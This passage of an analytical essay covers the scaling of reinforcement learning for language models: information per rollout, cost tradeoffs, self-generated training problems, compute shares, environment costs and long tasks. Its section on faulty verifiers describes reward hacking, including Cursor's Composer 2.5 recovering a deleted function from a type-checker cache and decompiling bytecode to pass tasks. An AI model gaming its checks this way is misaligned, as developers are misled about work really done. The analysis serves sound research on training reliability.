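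For agents, the count also misses information from the environment. An agent might look up a function's name in a program's documentation and use it to complete the task. Training then makes the agent more likely to write that name from memory. Specifying the name takes many bits, even though the reward supplied only one. One bit per rollout is a sound upper limit on what the verifier adds for a maths problem solved without tools, but it can be far below what an agent learns from a rollout in which it reads thousands of lines of outside text.

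The count also can't explain Ord's slopes by itself. If reinforcement learning were always 30,000 times less efficient, its curve would lie 4.5 orders of magnitude further to the right on a logarithmic axis, but it would be just as steep. A shallower slope requires efficiency to fall as training goes on, which could happen if rollouts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so a score that rises linearly with the logarithm of steps rises only half as fast with the logarithm of compute. Outsiders can't check whether this happened in o1, because OpenAI hasn't published its rollout lengths.

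Ord presents the count as an upper limit on learning. He notes that a bit about success may be worth more than a bit about a hastily written online comment, and that rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit. His best guess is that the shortage of information makes learning narrower, so models improve greatly at the tasks companies train them on but gain fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

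### Epoch AI's reply

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI objected that Ord reads his slopes from a few points on charts without axis values, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. The version with relative values answers part of this objection, because a slope on a logarithmic axis requires only ratios of compute. The small number of points and the undisclosed answer lengths remain problems.

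Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. Epoch cites a study in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. If a better algorithm doubled the slope on the o1 chart, reinforcement learning would be about as productive as test-time compute. Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100, and his figure of one million would fall to 1,000, or to 225 at Jones's rate.

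Those experiments show that the exchange rate between training and answering compute depends on the training method. They used much less compute than o1, though, and OpenAI's method may already have been better than GRPO, so OpenAI may not have had such an improvement available. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to use its reinforcement learning compute efficiently at first, because reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training.

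High test-time costs may also be short-lived, according to the reply. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach that score. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell by only a factor of about three in those eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year overall. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in a year and $500 to $2,000 in two.

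This fall comes partly from chips that are cheaper to use, software that generates tokens more efficiently, small models that learn to imitate larger ones, and models that learn to reason more briefly. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, since very small models may never become good general agents. Benchmarks may also overstate the decline, because models trained by imitation tend to do better on them than in other uses.

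Other estimates are higher but unstable. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the yearly fall in the cost of reaching fixed scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The median was a factor of 73 a year. An average weighted towards the more precise estimates was about 32,000, but it dropped to 27 when he left out the lowest score threshold, where the very expensive o1 distorted the trend.

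Falling costs weaken Ord's claim that test-time compute is a lasting burden. But when a newer model reaches an old score with fewer tokens, its developer has often achieved that saving through more training. The decline in cost is also for a fixed level of performance, so someone who always wants the best available result may keep spending as much as before, or more.

### When to pay once

The exchange rate matters to a developer only in combination with the size of its bills. Suppose a company has spent R on reinforcement learning and expects to answer N queries at a cost of q each. Ten times more reinforcement learning costs another 9R. If it is worth three times more test-time compute, the alternative is to triple the cost of every query, which adds 2qN. Training is cheaper when

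2qN > 9R

or when the company expects to spend more than 4.5 times R on answering queries. If ten times more training is worth ten times more test-time compute, as it might be with a better algorithm, the alternative adds 9qN, and training is cheaper as soon as that spending exceeds R. The table shows the break-even points for queries that cost one cent each.

| Spent on reinforcement learning so far | Cost of increasing it tenfold | Break-even if worth 3 times more test-time compute | Break-even if worth 10 times more |
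|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9 million | 450 million queries | 100 million queries |
| $10 million | $90 million | 4.5 billion queries | 1 billion queries |
| $100 million | $900 million | 45 billion queries | 10 billion queries |

This is why more reinforcement learning can be worthwhile even at a poor exchange rate. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raises total training compute by only about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Getting the same gain from longer answers would triple the cost of deployment. Each further tenfold increase takes ten times as much extra compute as the last but, by Ord's rule, still saves only a factor of three in tokens. The advantage therefore disappears as reinforcement learning becomes a large share of training compute.

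A popular product can receive enough queries to justify even the last row of the table. With 300 million users who each ask one question a day, it would pass the required 45 billion queries in five months. Developers make a similar choice in pre-training when they train a smaller model on more text than would be best for the training budget alone. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that using about 16 times more training compute can cut the compute needed for each answer to about a fifth. Graphcore Research's *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* summarises a study that recommends training smaller models for longer when developers expect around a billion requests.

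Falling costs favour waiting or paying per query over spending more on training. If demand is steady and the cost of a given result falls tenfold a year, all future queries cost as much as about five months of queries at today's price. If it falls fivefold a year, they cost as much as about seven and a half months of queries. The company with 300 million users would only just break even on a $900 million increase in training spending if costs fell tenfold a year, and would come out somewhat further ahead if they fell fivefold.

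The choice between training and test-time compute is easier for a question that someone asks only once. If an ordinary attempt costs $10 and 100 times more test-time compute would solve the problem, the answer costs $1,000. No $1,000 training run could do as well, unless the current model can't solve the problem no matter how long it reasons.

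## Can language models generate their own training problems, as self-play does?

AlphaZero needs only the rules of the game to generate unlimited practice through self-play, with an opponent of matching strength and an exact result for each game. For reasoning tasks, a developer has to find a separate source of problems, a way to match their difficulty to the model's ability, and a way to check the answers.

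Another advantage of games is that a player makes chess harder for its opponent by playing well, which is the skill the developer wants. A model that writes problems can make them hard in ways that teach nothing, such as by making them convoluted, ambiguous or impossible.

### Problems that Python can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model as both a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. Python also checks the solver's answers.

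The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate r, measured over several attempts at each task. The reward is 0 if r is 0 or 1, since such tasks give no training signal, and 1 − r otherwise. It is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times.

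The loop started from a single program that returns its own input. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in programming, improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on an average of programming and maths tests. Its maths average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it trained only on coding tasks. The overall score was 1.8 points above the previous best for a model of this size, but that earlier model, trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. From the same starting point, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, compared with 48.6% for training on the human-curated problems. Self-generated tasks therefore came close to human-curated ones at this scale but did not clearly beat them.

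Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

Adjusting the difficulty contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer's role unrewarded, the general-purpose model still rose from 39.8% to 45.4%, about four fifths of its gain with the full method. The score was lower, at 43.8%, when the proposer was not given examples of its earlier tasks, from which new tasks normally had to differ. Variety may therefore have mattered more than adjusting the difficulty.

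### The solver's own vote as the answer key

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without Python in *R-Zero*. They take turns training two copies of the same base model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes 8,000 maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. They treat the most common answer as correct, then train the solver only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match it.

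If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, because a pass-or-fail reward varies most at a success rate of 50% and so gives the solver the most to learn from.

The project page for *R-Zero* gives the average score on seven maths tests after each round:

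| Stage | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Trained on an untrained proposer's questions | 44.4% | 51.9% |
| After round 1 | 48.1% | 53.4% |
| After round 2 | 48.4% | 53.8% |
| After round 3 | 49.1% | 54.7% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The smaller model fell back to 46.5% in the fourth. Models with fewer parameters declined sooner, and one with 0.6 billion began to decline after the first round.

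The answer key also got worse. With Google's Gemini as the judge, 71% of the 4-billion-parameter model's majority answers were correct in the first round and only 42% in the fourth. The reward contributes to this decline because it favours questions on which the solver's answers are split, and the most common answer to those questions is more likely to be wrong.

Wrong answers can't be the only cause of the decline, since the smallest model got worse when 71% of its answer key was correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its key was correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output loses variety or amplifies its biases. When they used a single model for both roles, its performance peaked in the first round, and its answer key was less accurate from the start. Absolute Zero also uses a single model, but Python provides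 the answer key, so an overconfident solver can't corrupt it.

### What keeps the loop from collapsing

Later methods try to preserve variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that questions can look different while exercising the same skills, and that a proposer penalised for repetition only within a batch returns to old patterns in later rounds. It therefore compares questions across rounds and by the skills they require, and reports improvement over five rounds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human-written examples and mixes human-written problems into the training set. These experiments are still short. R-Zero's three rounds total 45 steps of solver training, compared with 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

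*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of the reward and of the filter on new tasks, in longer runs of up to 700 steps. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs, and the filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the reward for predictions measured only agreement among the model's own answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards tested.

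The training failed in two ways. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps it earned nearly the full reward while getting almost nothing right. When Python checked the answers, the training set filled with programs whose output varied between runs, so even a correct prediction could fail the check. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language in which every expression has exactly one value. This eliminated the second failure but not the first.

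Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through a fifth of the invalid programs, but fell to 0.4% when it let through two fifths. R-Zero has no comparable filter, because it checks whether the solver's answers agree, not whether the question has a correct answer.

Even with a strict filter, the model stopped improving after step 440. It had improved quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly as it reused old tasks. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for training. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems. Their reward may have contributed, since the formula they give rewards the proposer most for tasks the solver never solves. A reliable check can prevent collapse, but it doesn't ensure a supply of useful problems.

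### Language models that play games

A language model can also play real games against itself. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker) and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides in text, and the rules determine the winner. The method keeps a separate average result for each side of each game, so that an advantage from moving first doesn't count as skill. Without this correction, models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

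After 400 steps of self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on an average of eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge, none of which appeared in its training. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent failed because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

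The researchers found examples of reasoning that carried over from games to maths, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. But part of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly, as Du and colleagues found in a short run of maths training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points. These games also have little depth. Competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a model soon stops learning from an equally matched opponent, just as training in Hex stops helping once play is perfect.

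### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics is the kind of reasoning most like a board game. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a short command that advances the proof. The network that guides the tree search has 3 billion parameters and estimates how many steps remain, whereas AlphaZero's network estimates who will win. When a move splits the goal into several parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because every part needs a proof. The network learns from its own attempts only when they succeed.

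Mathematics has no single starting point, like the opening position in chess, from which a program could reach every problem. DeepMind therefore used a version of Gemini to translate about a million human-written problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong; in a test on 50 olympiad problems, the final version of the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. These errors did little damage because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so a mistranslated problem was still a valid exercise.

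A scheduling program helped keep the problems at a suitable difficulty, as an equal opponent does in self-play. It gave priority to new problems and those AlphaProof solved only sometimes, and it allowed more search after each failure. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips. Producing the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days, whereas the starting position in chess takes no compute to produce.

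For a hard problem, AlphaProof can also continue training at test time. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trains on these and the original. The table shows results on past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, and on past problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

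| Method | Compute per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Lengthening the search added roughly 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, and moving from the longer search to the longest training on variants added roughly 5. Even the smaller amount of variant training used 100 times as much compute as the longer search, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variants. Using 500 TPU-days on each of 160 problems would take as much compute as the whole main training run. The main run also made search more productive. The final network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with 300 search simulations, and earlier versions could not match that with far more simulations.

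Experts translated the 2024 olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of training on variants, but did not solve the two combinatorics problems. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

### Stepping stones to unsolved theorems

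AlphaProof's main training still depended on a million problems written by people. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026) tested how far a model can get by writing its own practice problems for a much smaller set of theorems. They gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, 3,323 theorems to prove. In each round, a proposer wrote an easier, related problem for every theorem the solver had not yet proved, and the solver made eight attempts at each original theorem and each new problem.

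The run lasted 200 rounds, long enough to expose a failure that shorter experiments can miss. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it learned to write needlessly complicated statements. In more than 80% of them, the conclusion to be proved was that at least one of several claims was true. To fix this, the researchers added a third copy of the model, the guide, which scored each problem for clarity and relevance to the target. They also read generated problems themselves and adjusted the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

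With the guide, the fitted ceiling was 7% higher than for the best method without generated problems, and the run passed that method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Using a different part of the training data changed the fitted ceilings by only about 1%. Practice problems also became more useful shortly before the solver proved their target. They may have led to the proof, but an improving solver would find both the practice problems and the target easier anyway.

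The small model eventually proved more of the theorems than a version with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. It isn't necessarily the better prover, because it had practised on these same theorems for 200 rounds and got credit for any theorem it had proved at any point. The result shows that generated problems can help a model prove more of a fixed set of theorems, but not how well the model would do on new ones.

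### Systems that work on open problems

Aristotle, a newer prover from the company Harmonic, also uses tree search. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it combines tree search with a model trained for proof search and a separate process that reasons in ordinary language. Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems and has moved on to research mathematics. Both it and another system, AxiomProver, have written Lean proofs for solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

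Aristotle combines several methods, and a proof's validity doesn't show which of them produced it, so these successes can't be credited to search or to self-generated problems. Finding a solution is also a different achievement from translating one into Lean. To measure what search contributes, a developer would have to run the same system without it at the same total compute. To measure what generated problems contribute, the developer would have to train a second version on human-written problems alone.

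### Which conditions carry over from games

| Setting | Source of new problems | Matching the model's level | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Automatic, through an equal opponent | Exact |
| Formal mathematics | Translations and variants of human problems | By success rate, sometimes with a guide | Exact for the statement as written |
| Short programs | The model | By success rate | Exact if the output never varies |
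| Maths in ordinary language | The model | By agreement among answers | A vote that becomes less reliable |

Formal mathematics and code can be checked exactly, which allows training to continue without collapsing, but neither automatically provides well-matched problems. A Lean proof establishes that a statement is true, but not that it was worth proving. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, whereas research also requires new ones, and they regard mathematical taste as an open question. The Python experiments have a similar limitation, since predicting the output of a short function is very different from maintaining a large program, where the hard part of checking is often specifying what the program should do.

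Outside these fields, a developer needs another way to tell which answers are correct. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver on questions that require a search engine, with no human-written questions or answers. Training then relies on outside evidence instead of the solver's own answers, but web pages can be wrong or out of date. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to creative writing or open conversation because such tasks have no clear standard of correctness.

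## What could make the gains level off?

When a training run reaches its ceiling, the developer may still make progress by starting another with a larger model, new problems or longer answers. Over several generations of models, gains are limited mainly by these inputs. They could level off if a company runs short of compute or good tasks, or if higher training scores no longer mean better work.

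### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

Reinforcement learning grew quickly in 2024 and 2025 because it started as a small part of training. Published estimates of its share differ, even for DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented case. Shortly after the model's release, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* put its main reinforcement learning run, which produced R1-Zero, at about 20% of pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues put the same run at 3.75%.

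Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3 × 10^24 for pre-training. It multiplied 8,000 steps by 65,536 solutions per step, 4,000 tokens per solution, 37 billion active parameters, and 8 FLOP per parameter and token. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many solutions it sampled per step, so Epoch AI took the number from DeepSeek's earlier work and called it the biggest source of uncertainty. The true number turned out to be 512, which is 128 times smaller. With that figure and the actual 10,400 steps, the same formula gives about 0.2% of pre-training compute, or less than 1% if solutions averaged 10,000 tokens.

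The 3.75% is a share of GPU-hours. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the R1-Zero run took 101,000 GPU-hours, while pre-training took about 2.7 million. The share of GPU-hours is much larger than the share of FLOP because the chips were mostly idle during reinforcement learning, performing roughly 1–3% of their peak arithmetic by the numbers above, compared with about 23% in pre-training. A developer pays for idle chips too, so GPU-hours are the better guide to cost. The later stages that turned R1-Zero into R1 bring the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of pre-training.

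Other models vary widely in how much compute they use for reinforcement learning relative to pre-training. In its 2025 analysis of how far reasoning models can scale, Epoch AI estimated less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both had first learned from the solutions of other reasoning models, so their figures are a poor guide to what a company at the frontier needs. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute about tenfold from o1 to o3. Khatri and colleagues describe a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 depicted the compute for reinforcement learning and pre-training as roughly equal.

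Cursor has since used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than the original developer used to pre-train its base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports, from Cursor's launch graphic, that about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's additional training. That is nearly six times the compute behind the base model, but it includes further pre-training on code as well as reinforcement learning.

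The share determines what the next tenfold increase costs. If reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

The last column of the table shows how long it would take a company to have enough compute for this if its total training compute grew fourfold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend.

| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | Total compute multiplied by | Time needed at fourfold growth a year |
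|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5 months |
| 100% | 5.5 | 15 months |
| 570% | 8.7 | 19 months |

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning compute could keep growing tenfold every few months for perhaps another year before it caught up with the compute used in the rest of training. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, growing tenfold every four months brings three such gains a year. Growing fourfold a year brings only 0.6 of one, so compute growth would contribute a fifth as much each year as before.

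Companies can postpone this somewhat. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the runs behind released models made up about 10% of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. The figure was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. A company that raised the share from 10% to 50% could make its final runs five times larger, but only once, and it would have to give up many of the experiments that lead to better methods.

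Compute budgets are also still growing. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

Better methods can also replace compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some of these advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

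Reinforcement learning works better on a better base model, as Rush notes in *A technical report on Composer 2*, so developers can't put all their new compute into it. Pretraining and reinforcement learning will therefore probably have to grow together. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget, limited compute slows the gains but does not stop them.

### Finding enough good tasks

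A larger run also needs more tasks for the model to practise on. For *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, Barber and Denain (2026) interviewed 18 people from AI companies and from startups that sell environments to them. A typical environment is a copy of a website such as Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. A plain copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack about $300,000, though one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Most individual tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

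Money for tasks is not yet the tightest constraint. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments over a year, which would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. Microsoft's long maths run drew on more than 5 million problems, and buying 5 million agent tasks would cost $1–10 billion. By comparison, OpenAI alone was expected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026.

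The people interviewed worried more about quality. Companies can find experts to write tasks, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't just handing in a language model's output. One researcher complained that many copies of websites are buggy and useless because their makers used AI carelessly to write them.

Tasks also need the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the developer can't rule that out until a person solves it. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The developer therefore has to keep replacing tasks with harder ones as the model improves.

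Poor tasks also waste compute. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate how much a developer spends on training a model on one task. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which costs $480. Reusing the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400, so they conclude that saving money on a $100 task makes no sense.

Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, and their estimate is high. They took the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, which used 16. With 16, the cost is $120 per run and $600 over five runs. Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, independently guesses that the compute for a hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000. The basic argument still holds at these lower figures, because it would still be worth paying hundreds of dollars for a task that makes good use of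 the compute.

Spending on tasks has kept rising. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, said in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months before (interview in Kantrowitz (2026), *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Later that year, the investor Brian Zhan said in a conference talk, *The RL Environment Land Grab*, that leading companies were budgeting billions for environments.

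Developers can also have models make the tasks. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported using 25 times more synthetic tasks than in Composer 2. Cursor needed them because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems, and Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones during the run. For one kind of task, an agent takes a working program with a large set of tests and deletes a feature without breaking the rest. The model being trained must then rebuild the feature, and the tests for it serve as the verifier. Starting from real code helps with the lack of variety that limits models when they invent problems from nothing.

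Greenblatt argued in 2025 that better environments were unlikely to speed progress up as some people expected, because AI companies had been improving their environments all along and the existing trend already reflected it. By the same reasoning, progress would probably fall below the trend if environments stopped improving. He also doubted that models would suddenly become able to build good environments on their own. He expected them to help people build mediocre ones first, so any effect should appear gradually.

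So far, the need for tasks has made progress more expensive but hasn't stopped it. It could slow progress if quality control keeps depending on skilled managers, because a company can't add managers as quickly as it can add chips.

### When the verifier is wrong

A faulty verifier can be worse than a missing one, because the model learns to exploit it. Suppose honest attempts at a hard programming task succeed 40% of the time. In 1% of its attempts, the model instead uses a hole in the tests, and this trick passes 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning favours whatever passes more often, so cheating spreads:

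| Attempts that cheat | Score according to the verifier | Tasks really done |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 50% | 68% | 20% |
| 99% | 94% | 0.4% |

The training curve looks excellent throughout. If honest attempts succeeded 98% of the time, the same training would get rid of the cheating instead. The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks, which developers turn to as their models improve. More compute also gives the model more chances to find a loophole. A trick that appears once in a million attempts would almost certainly turn up in a run as long as R1-Zero's, which had 5.3 million rollouts, and GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes.

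Cursor encountered reward hacking in its synthetic tasks. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of the deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools but does not say how common they were. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave the simpler example of a model looking up later versions of the code that already contain the fix. They considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

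Experiments in which models wrote their own problems showed how much damage a bad check can do. Accuracy on Pu and colleagues' Python tasks collapsed once the filter let through two fifths of the invalid programs, and R-Zero's answer key became less accurate over four rounds. Errors could compound more with such problems than with a fixed set of purchased tasks.

A weak verifier can limit how much compute a developer can usefully spend on training, as in the final stage of DeepSeek's training for R1. That stage lasted 1,700 steps and combined rule-based checks with learned reward models, one of which DeepSeek had trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge helpfulness. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, to limit reward hacking. By contrast, it trained R1-Zero against rule-based checks for 10,400 steps. If a reward is safe for only a few hundred steps, training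 for longer won't bring further improvement until the developer builds a better reward.

Reward hacking can therefore stop real progress on a task, no matter how much compute the developer adds. Across a whole training programme, it mostly adds work rather than stopping progress, because developers can watch for tricks, fix the tests and discard bad tasks. Barber and Denain were told that this takes many iterations. Nobody has published evidence on whether the repairs take more work as models get better at finding flaws to exploit.

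Zhan thinks this problem is inherent in environments that people build, which he calls "gameable by construction". He would prefer rewards from the physical world, such as the results of experiments on new materials. A laboratory measurement is harder to game than a unit test, but it may take days.

### What long tasks cost

Longer tasks give fewer rewards for the same compute. The table assumes that a model generates 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1, and that the developer's hardware generates 100 billion tokens a day in total. Each rollout gives at most one bit of reward, as in Ord's count, and the price is again $15 per million tokens.

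| Tokens per rollout | Time to write | Rollouts per day | Most bits of reward per million tokens | Cost of 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 minutes | 10 million | 100 | $2.40 |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes | 1 million | 10 | $24 |
| 1 million | 5.6 hours | 100,000 | 1 | $240 |
| 10 million | 2.3 days | 10,000 | 0.1 | $2,400 |

More chips would produce more rollouts per day but would not make any single rollout finish sooner. If each of 10,400 training steps had to wait for new rollouts, the run would take 24 days with 10,000 tokens per rollout and 6.6 years with a million. PipelineRL avoids most of the wait, and Khatri and colleagues got the best results with it when they let training run up to eight steps ahead of the rollouts. Even if training made eight updates in the time one rollout takes, the million-token run would last about ten months. To shorten it further, a developer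 would have to use fewer and larger steps or generate tokens faster.

Neither remedy helps when the delay comes from outside the computer. If an experiment takes three days, a model can learn from at most about 120 successive rounds of experiments in a year.

Rollouts are getting longer quickly. Erdil and colleagues put the average for advanced training tasks at about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Citing fivefold annual growth, they expected it to reach half a million a year later. In May 2026, Cursor described rollouts that can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, which fits that forecast. If length grows fivefold a year while compute grows fourfold, a developer can run a fifth fewer rollouts each year.

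In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord uses METR's tests of o3 to estimate roughly how long rollouts need to be at the frontier. The model could use about 16 million tokens per task, including both those it read and those it wrote, and it succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens. A developer would have needed rollouts of that length to train at a 50% success rate, which is the most informative.

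As tasks get longer, it also gets harder to tell which decisions mattered. Suppose one type of mistake lowers the chance of success from 50% to 49%. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 20,000 rollouts with the mistake and 20,000 without it. At half a million tokens each, these would cost $300,000. A developer doesn't pay this for every decision, because the same rollouts provide evidence about many of them, but small mistakes in long tasks are still likely to remain after training.

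For Composer 2.5, Cursor dealt with this by giving feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the final reward hardly changes, because the model makes hundreds of other calls and may still finish the task. Cursor inserts a hint just before the bad call, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for the next tokens. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. A single rollout can supply far more than one bit of information this way, but a person or program must recognise the mistake and write the hint.

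Partial credit is a simpler way to get more information from each rollout. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts a model could use more than a few. Partial credit also gives the model more to exploit, since each intermediate reward needs its own reliable check.

None of this has prevented models from getting better at long tasks. In October 2025 Ord cited a doubling of METR's time horizon every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured a doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours. Models may learn much of what a long task requires by practising shorter ones, and a more efficient model needs fewer tokens for the same amount of human work. Long tasks require more compute per reward,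 and those that depend on slow real-world events also limit the pace of progress, but the measurements so far show no sign that long tasks stop it.

### Work that software cannot check

If practice on maths and code improved models at everything, developers would need few other environments. There is some evidence for broad gains. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss (the error in predicting text) but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Part of that gap may reflect where companies put their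 effort.

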